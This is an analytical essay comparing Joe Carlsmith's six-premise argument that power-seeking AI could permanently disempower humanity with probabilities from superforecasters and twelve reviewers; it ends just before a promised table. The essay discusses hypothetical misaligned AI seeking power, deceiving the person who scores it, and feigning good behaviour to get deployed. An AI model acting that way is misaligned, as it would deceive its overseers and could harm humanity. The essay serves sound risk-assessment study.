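# Superforecasters' Probabilities for the Premises of the Power-Seeking AI Argument

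## The six-premise argument and its author's probabilities

According to the power-seeking AI argument, advanced AI systems whose objectives differ from what their designers intended could permanently take power from humans, which would destroy most of the future's potential value. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance that all six would come true by 2070. Professional superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about world affairs, reviewed the same premises in 2022 and 2023. Their median probability for the whole argument was 1%.

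The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions that would resolve within months or a year, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of online volunteers. Each year it named the best 2% of them superforecasters and grouped them into teams, according to an accompanying AI Impacts blog post. The company Good Judgment now also recruits from its public forecasting site, which has more than 100,000 users. Top performers there can qualify as professionals based on their accuracy, the quality of their forecasts and other factors, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*. Carlsmith's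 premises run to 2070, much further ahead than the year or so over which the tournament tested forecasts.

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that later funded the superforecasters' review of it. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long for an Oxford University Press volume. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of that volume's editors, thinks a central step of the argument is unproven but still treats Carlsmith's wording as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

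### The premises and their terms

Every premise carries the date 2070, and each one after Timelines supposes that all the earlier ones have come true.

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems", a class of powerful AI agents.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look at least superficially attractive to deploy.
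4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith said he used 2070 to remind his listeners that they would probably live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He did not base the date on any deep theory.

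APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Under Carlsmith's definitions, a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, based on models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a planner but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board.

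An APS system need not match humans at everything, and it can be made up of many smaller programs working together. Carlsmith deliberately defined the term to include some systems too weak to be much of a threat on their own. That makes the Timelines premise easier to satisfy, and it should make forecasters somewhat slower to assume that these systems could overpower anyone.

Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in a special sense. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and the only way, or the cheapest way, to make a table is out of flammable wood. Then, in his usage, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. So the premise can be true even if nobody particularly wants AI systems that plan and understand power, as long as such systems are the cheapest way to get something people do want.

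The Alignment Difficulty premise relies on the concept of a practically PS-aligned system, where "PS" stands for power-seeking. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. It resembles an employee cleverly stealing from the company, rather than one giving a bad presentation through lack of skill. A practically PS-aligned system never seeks power in this misaligned way on any input it actually receives, though it might on inputs it never receives. Developers can therefore meet this standard partly by limiting what a system can do and where they use it, without getting its objectives exactly right. Carlsmith reserves the term "fully PS-aligned" for systems that meet a much stricter standard, behaving well on every physically possible input, but his argument does not depend on it.

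Carlsmith adapts his definition of an existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord: an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Extinction is one example. Another could be humans surviving but losing all say over what happens next, and the sixth premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe.

### From six probabilities to one

All of Carlsmith's figures after the one for Timelines are conditional probabilities: each gives the chance of one thing on the supposition that certain others have happened. Take a commuter whose train runs late on 30% of mornings, and who misses a connecting bus on 60% of those late mornings. The chance of a late train and a missed bus on the same morning is 30% × 60% = 18%. In symbols this is the chain rule,

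P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the upright bar means "given". The 60% applies only to late mornings. Over all mornings, the punctual ones included, the commuter might miss the bus just 20% of the time, and anyone who put 20% into the sum by mistake would get 6%, a third of the right answer.

With more events the rule simply runs on, each new factor conditional on everything before it. Carlsmith's sum is

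65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

| Premise | Probability given all earlier premises | Probability that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% probability that AI would disempower humanity by 2070 applies only if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which he thought about 14% likely. His two 40% estimates lower the overall probability most. Had he put both at 80%, the product would have been about 21%.

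Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits a philosopher who wants to attack them one at a time. But multiplying their unconditional probabilities would not give the probability that all of them are true, for the same reason that the commuter's 20% gave the wrong answer.

### The reasons behind each figure

Carlsmith did little new work on the Timelines premise. He based his 65% on his own sense of where AI was heading, informed by expert opinion and by investigations at Open Philanthropy. One of these, a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Depending on how the question was worded, experts in 2017 gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers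 by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith concluded that the exact survey numbers deserved little weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, though anything under 10% seemed weirdly confident to him, and he invited readers with other forecasts to use their own.

Carlsmith gave Incentives a higher probability, 80%, mainly because many of the things people want from AI seem to require planning and a broad understanding of the world. In his talk he mentioned running companies, helping to design policy and serving as a personal assistant. He also gave some weight to the chance that the most efficient training methods would produce such systems anyway, or that planning would emerge as a by-product when developers optimise a large network for something else.

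The remaining 20% reflects Carlsmith's distrust of his own intuitions. He believes people have a poor record of predicting what a machine will need to do a task from how humans do it. For example, it was unclear to him whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft, does any high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it. Perhaps collections of narrow, specialised programs will do most of the valuable work without amounting to an APS system.

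Carlsmith's worry about Alignment Difficulty starts with how developers make machine-learning systems. They search for a system that scores well on some measurable behaviour, without setting its objectives directly or understanding them well. Carlsmith sees two ways this could go wrong. The measure may be a poor stand-in for what people want. If the score is human approval, for example, a sufficiently capable system might earn a perfect score by deceiving the person scoring it. Or the system may do well on the measure while pursuing something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to care about food, sex and status, and they invented contraception.

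To explain why a wrong objective would lead to power-seeking in particular, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that agents do not necessarily pursue whatever would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the conclusion that humans would be disempowered requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The known examples of misaligned objectives, such as a game-playing agent that hoards keys instead of opening chests, do not come close to showing this.

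Carlsmith had considered a version of this objection. He replies that most people will never try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, so human restraint may be due in large part to how hard power is to get. This only partly answers the objection, because crossing a street harms nobody and Thorstad's point concerns agents who would have to sacrifice other things they value. Carlsmith also lists instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions might mislead.

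Carlsmith gave this premise 40%, so he thought it more likely false than true. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but the premise concerns only practical PS-alignment, and he thought that training hard against any power-seeking developers can observe might help a lot. A system that feigned good behaviour to get deployed would need a rather particular pattern of incentives, and developers would be watching for it. Liability, regulation and their own safety would also give them reasons not to release a doubtful system. But some developers may misjudge how well they can control a very profitable system, or may release it knowing the risk because a competitor will if they don't.

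Carlsmith's probability rises back to 65% for High-Impact Failures. If Incentives and Alignment Difficulty are both true, developers are probably already building systems that are both dangerous and tempting. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination, which he compared to climate change, and he expected the less responsible actors to go first and put pressure on the rest. He did not go higher mainly because the premise requires damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, which companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid. Smaller accidents would probably come earlier and serve as warnings. The systems might also be too limited in capability, or in how far ahead they plan, to do that much harm.

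Carlsmith keeps Disempowerment down at 40% mainly because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of humanity losing control of the world. On the figures he cites, a trillion dollars equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Further harm is especially likely to be prevented if AI capabilities grow gradually, leaving time for product recalls, new laws or outright bans. Societies have held back from technologies before, including human cloning. A power-seeking system would also need computing resources and money, and it would have to hide what it was doing from people trying to stop it. On the other hand, Carlsmith writes that "things are looking dire" if misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, since this would show that people could not reliably align such systems or prevent their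 deployment.

Carlsmith assigned 95% to the catastrophe premise, which he says he thought about least. He thought it very likely that if humans permanently lost power without choosing to, most of the future's potential value would be lost. It might not be if the AI systems in charge created something good, which some people expect because they think sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on the right values. Carlsmith considers intelligence a bad reason to expect convergence, though he finds other possible reasons harder to assess. Thorstad lists other reasons philosophers have denied the premise. Some hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, and others that our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. These disagreements are about what is valuable, so skill at predicting events cannot settle them.

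### How far he trusted the result

Carlsmith asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". He did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where someone must later rule on which bets were right. Nobody has a test for "strong incentives" or "superficially attractive", and he introduces even the trillion-dollar figure with "say". Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities for a premise because they are picturing different events. He considered the overall question, whether AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2070, less ambiguous than the individual premises.

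Carlsmith's low-end and high-end guesses for the six premises multiplied to about 0.1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The superforecasters' 1% is therefore at the low end of his central estimates in 2021 and well above his lowest guess. He also doubted his vantage point. The scenario seemed to him one very specific way for the future to go, and such stories usually turn out wrong. He discussed it most with friends and colleagues who were already worried about AI.

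Even if all six probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, Carlsmith says that someone with no strong incentive to build a dangerous APS system might do so out of scientific curiosity, or that systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for cases like these. His figure also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong humans, and any that happen after 2070.

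Carlsmith also worried that splitting an outcome into many steps might itself lower the final probability, an alleged error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. As a partial check, he reworked the argument with three premises: 65% for Timelines, 35% for Alignment Difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and 20% for disempowerment on the scale of an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result. But he had tried to make the two versions consistent, so their agreement proves little.

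In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, and readers cannot tell from the total which ones changed. Raising Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 80% would double the product, but so would modest increases in the first five premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. Any premise-by-premise comparison therefore has to use his 2021 figures. By 2023, the superforecasters' 1% for the overall risk was less than a tenth of his updated estimate, compared with a fifth of his original one.

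## How the superforecaster panel worked and what it answered

The panel began as a project of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund also announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its mind about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that the fund's views on AI affected how it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he thought outsiders had scrutinised those views too little. He found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable", though perhaps somewhat low overall. He said he would probably change his own probabilities if someone convinced him that the premises deserved much higher or lower ones.

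Good Judgment was also to choose a group of superforecasters for the prize, who would review some of the entries and recommend any awards the fund had wrongly refused. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that the spending was a mistake. Beckstead called the superforecasters "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people", but acknowledged that they had proved unusually accurate only about shorter-term events. The panel that reviewed Carlsmith's report also answered four supplementary questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a human can. Three of these questions closely match the prize's propositions, so the two projects were probably planned together.

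FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after the panel had given its first answers. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. Open Philanthropy took over the superforecasters' review under a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company it had hired once before, in 2020. That is $7,000 for each of the 33 forecasters who eventually took part, before subtracting Good Judgment's own costs.

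The organisation paying for the review employed Carlsmith, whose report was under review. If this had any effect, it presumably pushed the panel towards agreeing with him, and the first funder also took the danger seriously. But the panel's overall figure was well below Carlsmith's, so deference to the funders is a poor explanation of its answers.

### The questionnaire

According to Carlsmith, the superforecasters filled in a form very similar to the one Open Philanthropy had given to twelve other reviewers of the report, mostly philosophers and AI safety researchers. In Open Philanthropy's form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewer first reads the report, summarises its argument and comments on whether it is clear and convincing. The reviewer then goes through the report part by part, raising any objections and giving a probability for each premise. Near the end, the form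 lists Carlsmith's own six probabilities and their 5% product, and the reviewer says whether any of them look unreasonable and gives an overall probability.

The form asks only for "rough subjective probabilities" and says that short answers are fine. A footnote uses bets to explain what such a probability means. Suppose you could win $10,000 either if a certain celebrity becomes the next president or if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If you would rather bet on the die, you think the celebrity has less than a 10% chance. Defined this way, a probability has a definite meaning even when there are no statistics to base it on.

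Superforecasters answered one question that the other reviewers did not, about whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a different result from estimating the probability of the whole outcome directly. The question included a description of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting an outcome into many steps.

Carlsmith's figures appear both in his report and on the form, so the panel had seen them when it answered. People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates closer to it than they otherwise would. This tendency may have reduced some of the differences between the panel's answers and Carlsmith's, but it cannot explain them.

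A more serious difficulty is that the premises are loosely worded, as Carlsmith had acknowledged. One of the earlier reviewers wrote that it was hard to know what to picture when asked about a trillion dollars of damage, because it might be a pandemic, a financial crash or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening than others as signs of what was coming. The same reviewer asked whether humanity would count as disempowered in a world dominated by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replied that he tends to think of literal emulations as humans in the relevant sense. If they were not, he said, the answer would depend on how intentional the transition had been, and he admitted that some such scenarios were edge cases under his definitions. One member of the superforecaster panel gave two full sets of answers, one for each of two definitions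 of "strategic awareness".

Still, the panel, the twelve reviewers and Carlsmith all gave probabilities for the same six premises, so readers can compare their estimates premise by premise. This is unusual in arguments about AI risk, where people often give a single probability of "doom", using definitions and dates that differ from person to person.

The procedure cannot show whether the panel's figures are accurate. The timelines premise could prove true well before 2070 but cannot prove false until then, and the later premises can be tested only if all the earlier ones come true. Even waiting until 2071 would not help much in choosing between the panel's 1% and Carlsmith's 5%. If no such catastrophe has happened by then, the panel will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Carlsmith 95%, so the evidence would favour the panel by a ratio of only 99 to 95.

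### Two rounds of answers

In September 2022, Good Judgment collected the first round of answers from 21 superforecasters, who each worked alone. Ten described themselves as AI experts and eleven were generalists. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a private platform where the forecasters could work together, challenge each other's views and revise their figures. Twelve more superforecasters joined at this stage. In spring 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates. Carlsmith explains that the final medians use each person's latest forecast as of that round. A median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, or the midpoint of the middle two when there is an even number of answers.

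| Premise | First-round median, September 2022 | Final median, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall probability that all six are true | 0.3% | 1% |

The medians for the first three premises rose and those for the last three fell. By spring the panel was more confident that people would be able to build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find it hard to make them safe, but it thought this was less likely to end in disaster. The median for Disempowerment fell by nearly two thirds and the one for Catastrophe by almost half, while those for Incentives and High-Impact Failures changed by only five percentage points. The overall probability more than tripled, even though the product of the six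 medians fell.

The change may have come from discussion, if the superforecasters talked each other out of weak arguments, but it may also have come from changes in the panel's membership and in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and at least one of these releases probably affected some answers to the Timelines question.

The twelve new members alone could have produced the whole change. If none of the original 21 forecasters changed an answer and all twelve newcomers answered every question, seven newcomers at or below 25% would have been enough to bring the median for High-Impact Failures down to 25%. Ten of the original answers were already at or below 25%, so there would have been seventeen such answers out of 33. Under the same assumptions, the other premises would have required between eight and ten newcomers at or beyond the final median. Some of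 the original forecasters probably did change their answers, since the platform existed to let people revise their views. But Carlsmith published individual answers only from the first round, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the newcomers from that of discussion or the news.

The panel gave 21 separate opinions in September, but the second round followed months of shared discussion. Members may have converged because they had heard better arguments, or because a few confident people had persuaded the others. The final medians reflect more thought and more people, but the 33 judgments behind them are not independent.

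### The spread behind the medians

First-round answers to most questions varied widely. Probabilities ranged from 5% to 91.5% for Timelines and from 0.001% to 100% for High-Impact Failures. Even without the five lowest and five highest answers, the range for High-Impact Failures was 5% to 50%.

The individual answers, which Carlsmith published under numbers instead of names, also show that forecasters could agree about one part of the argument and disagree completely about the next. Here are two pairs:

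| Premise | Expert 8 | Generalist 6 | Generalist 2 | Generalist 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | 85% | 5% | 90% |
| Incentives | 100% | 95% | 50% | 99% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| High-Impact Failures | 0.001% | 100% | 25% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 1% | 20% | 40% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| Overall | 0.000002% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Expert 8 and Generalist 6 were certain that, given the first two premises, safe APS systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive to deploy. Generalist 6 was also certain that such systems would then do at least a trillion dollars of damage, while Expert 8 put the chance at one in 100,000. Generalist 6's overall probability was 12%, and Expert 8's was one in 50 million.

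Generalists 2 and 9 gave the same overall probability, 0.1%, for nearly opposite reasons. Generalist 2 thought APS systems were very unlikely to be possible by 2070 but would be quite dangerous if they were. Generalist 9 expected them to be possible but thought humanity would almost certainly keep control. The same news about AI could therefore change their forecasts by very different amounts. If both learned that APS systems would definitely be possible by 2070 and kept their other answers, the product of Generalist 2's six figures would rise twentyfold, to about 2.4%, while Generalist 9's would rise by a ninth and stay below 0.1%.

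On Catastrophe, the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the panel split into two camps. Nine forecasters gave it 95% or more, seven gave it 20% or less, and only four gave figures in between. The median of 76.5% is the midpoint between one person's 75% and another's 78%, and few others were close to it. If three of the nine had moved to the low camp, the median would have dropped to 35%. The fall to 40% in the final round could therefore have come from a few people changing camps, or from a group of newcomers who mostly belonged to the low camp, rather than from the typical panel member becoming much less worried about losing control to AI.

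The overall probabilities also had a gap in the middle. Of the eighteen forecasters who gave a single number, thirteen gave 0.8% or less and five gave 5% or more. So more than a quarter of them gave a probability at least as high as Carlsmith's 2021 estimate.

The median hides this minority. The median of the 18 overall figures is 0.25%, which rounds to the published 0.3%, but their mean is about 2.6%, ten times as high. One extreme answer can't move a median far, but this also means that the forecaster who said 15% would have had the same effect on it by saying 0.5%. When most people think a disaster is very unlikely and a few think it fairly likely, the choice between the median and the mean can affect the result more than anything the forecasters discuss. Neither figure alone represents what superforecasters think, and a reader who sees only the 1% would not guess how little the first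 21 agreed.

### AI experts and generalists

The medians below compare the answers of forecasters who considered themselves AI experts with those of the rest. They are calculations from the individual first-round answers, not published results, and they leave out the few answers that were not single numbers.

| Premise | Median of the 10 AI experts | Median of the 11 generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
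| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Overall | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The experts thought it more likely than the generalists did that building safe APS systems would be much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones. Yet their probability that such systems, once deployed, would do a trillion dollars of damage was only a third of the generalists'. Perhaps they had more faith in testing, or in developers' willingness to keep a doubtful system off the market. The two groups gave almost the same probability for Disempowerment.

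The largest difference by far is on Catastrophe. This premise is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith also points out, and knowledge of AI seems less relevant to it than to the other premises. Knowing how neural networks work does not seem like a reason to lower an answer from 96.5% to 20%. The experts may have pictured a milder kind of disempowerment, or felt more sympathy for AI systems as successors. The difference may also be due to chance in who was on the panel.

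Groups this small can easily differ by chance. If one of the experts who gave High-Impact Failures 2% or less had said 30% instead, the experts' median would have risen from 13.5% to 25%. If two experts had moved from the bottom of the range to the top on Catastrophe, that median would have risen from 20% to 64%. Nine forecasters gave Catastrophe 95% or more, and only two of them were experts. If the ten "expert" labels had been assigned at random among the 21 forecasters, two or fewer of those nine would have received one about 6% of the time. That would mildly suggest a real difference between the groups if Catastrophe had been the only premise examined, but it is weaker evidence because it is the most striking of several comparisons.

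The "expert" label is also loose, since the forecasters applied it to themselves. A machine-learning engineer and someone who had followed AI closely for years might both have claimed it. The experts' median for the overall probability was lower than the generalists', but an expert also gave the panel's highest estimate, 15%. The split is weak evidence of how AI expertise affects people's views on this argument, but it is a reason to look at what individual forecasters wrote.

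### Gaps and corrections in the data

After discussing it with Good Judgment, Carlsmith changed two forecasters' entries before publishing the first-round figures. Expert 10 had given two sets of answers, and the extra set was distorting the medians, so Carlsmith averaged the two. This is a reasonable compromise, but it produces figures that Expert 10 may never have believed under either definition. One of these figures, 78%, helps determine the Catastrophe median. Leaving Expert 10 out would change that median only slightly, to 75%.

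The other change was to Generalist 8's answers, several of which were listed as 0.01% in the data Carlsmith received. He judged that the person's written review did not support such a precise figure, so he replaced the numbers with "No answer" for Alignment Difficulty, "Less than .5%" for Disempowerment, "<.5% or 5%" for Catastrophe and "Well below .5%" for the overall probability. The medians exclude these entries because they are not single numbers.

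Carlsmith's removal of four 0.01% figures had little effect on the medians. Restoring them would lower the median for Disempowerment from 13.5% to 12%, for Catastrophe from 76.5% to 75%, and for the overall probability from 0.25% to 0.2%. Alignment Difficulty would stay at 50%. The edit still deserves scrutiny because it removed very low figures given by people who disagreed with him, but he disclosed both of his changes when he published the data.

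Two other forecasters did not give a single number for the overall probability. Generalist 3 wrote "Less than 1%". Generalist 10's entry is "20% or around 0%", which might make this person one of the most worried forecasters or one of the least. The first-round median for the overall probability stays between 0.2% and 0.4% whatever numbers these two forecasters and Generalist 8 meant.

Good Judgment dates the panel's final medians to April 2023, while Carlsmith dates them to May. Both dates fall after the release of GPT-4, so the discrepancy makes little difference to what the panel could have known.

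Good Judgment says three forecasters kept their written reviews private, but Carlsmith lists four, all AI experts. By his count, the public can read the reviews of all eleven generalists but only six of the ten experts. The four withheld reviews include those of Expert 8, who considered alignment certain to be difficult and a trillion dollars of damage almost impossible, and of two of the five forecasters who put the overall probability at 5% or more.

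## The reviewers' figures and where the three groups part

The twelve reviewers whose answers Open Philanthropy published disagreed even more than the superforecasters did. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million (David Thorstad), to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The median was 2.75%, between the panel's 1% and Carlsmith's 5%.

These totals don't show where the groups disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. The largest difference by far is over the step from a trillion dollars of damage to humanity permanently losing control.

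### Who the reviewers were

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* names ten of the twelve reviewers. Thorstad, David Wallace, Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney are philosophers. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, and later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Ben Garfinkel worked on AI governance at Oxford. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, described himself in his August 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy as "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

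The other two named reviewers had ties to forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 AI Impacts blog post about what the Good Judgment Project had learned, gave an overall probability of 65%. Eli Lifland, who belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave 30%. People interested in forecasting therefore do not always give low estimates.

Carlsmith says that Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews from various sources, but he does not say how it chose the reviewers. Some of them already knew the argument well. Carlsmith thanks Garfinkel and Soares in his report for their earlier input. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that the report would surely have changed his views on more points if he had not already encountered many of them in drafts and in conversation with Carlsmith. At least one other reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined to make their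 review public.

Open Philanthropy's reviewers included people skeptical of arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel had already questioned the classic arguments in a podcast interview that Carlsmith cites. Thorstad, now at Vanderbilt University, has continued to dispute the power-seeking argument, including its mathematical versions in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Wallace gave Carlsmith's argument an overall probability of 2%, but he evidently still took the wider danger seriously. As Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, he later signed the 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

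### Twelve sets of answers

The table lists the reviewers from lowest to highest overall probability. The medians in the last row were calculated from the individual answers and are not published results.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
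| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
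| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none | none | none | none | none | above 77% |
| Median | 70% | 80% | 57.5% | 65% | 50% | 85% | 2.75% |

Soares has only one premise figure in the table because he answered the three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave 85% for Timelines, 95% for a version of Alignment Difficulty that does not assume strong incentives, and 95% for the claim that deployed, misaligned systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he thought a bit too low. Most of the remaining 23% chance of survival (15 percentage points) comes from the possibility that AI takes longer than he expects.

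Soares also replaced Carlsmith's concept of dangerous AI systems with his own. He had in mind systems that can carry out long, deep chains of thought, and he did not think it mattered much whether they were strategically aware. He expected the substitution to cause few problems but acknowledged that it might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith.

Anonymous 2 gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty and mostly gave limits instead of exact numbers. For Timelines, the reviewer may have meant either more than 99% or more than 0.99%. The answer on Catastrophe, far below 0.1%, may come from a misreading. The question asks how bad permanent disempowerment would be if it happened, so taken literally, the answer means that it would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. Someone who forgot to assume the earlier premises were true might give the same figure without believing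 this.

Wallace gave no probability for Catastrophe. His other five figures multiply to 1.7%, so his overall estimate of 2% implies he was almost certain of it. His estimate is low mainly because he thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070. Raising his Timelines figure to 100% and keeping the other four would raise the product from 1.7% to 17%.

These gaps affect the medians only modestly. The Timelines median would be 65% if Anonymous 2 had meant about 1%. Leaving out the same reviewer's answer on Catastrophe would raise the median for that premise from 85% to 90%, and counting Soares's 95% as an answer on Alignment Difficulty would raise the median there from 57.5% to 65%.

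Thorstad's total drew the most attention. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Reviews*, one reader reported guffawing at it and advised the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, but also found some of the figures ridiculous. Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. If he had given both 40%, as Carlsmith did, his six figures would multiply to 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's totals. He was less sceptical of some other premises, giving Timelines a higher probability than Carlsmith did and Catastrophe 98%.

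### The three sets of figures side by side

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' medians | Panel's final medians, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

For the first three premises, the figures in each row differ by at most 18 percentage points. The panel's figure is the highest each time, though on Alignment Difficulty it is only half a point above the reviewers'. On the later premises, the reviewers' figures are within 10 points of Carlsmith's, while the panel's are at least 35 points below both.

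Few of the individual reviewers were as sceptical about the later premises as the typical superforecaster. Only Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 25% or less. Only Thorstad and Anonymous 2 gave Disempowerment 5% or less, and seven of the eleven who answered gave it at least 50%. On Catastrophe, only Anonymous 2's doubtful answer was below the panel's 40%. The three philosophers who answered gave this premise 80%, 90% and 98%, though it is largely about value and philosophers might seem the people most likely to find reasons for denying it.

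The figures also come from different dates. Carlsmith's are from April 2021, and most of the reviews followed within months, but the superforecasters gave their last answers after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Recent progress in AI may explain why they considered APS systems more likely, but it is harder to see why it would have made them so much less worried about what such systems might do.

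### Where the gap opens

The table below shows the running product of each set of figures after each premise. The last column divides Carlsmith's figure for that premise alone by the panel's, so a ratio above 1 means that Carlsmith gave the premise a higher probability.

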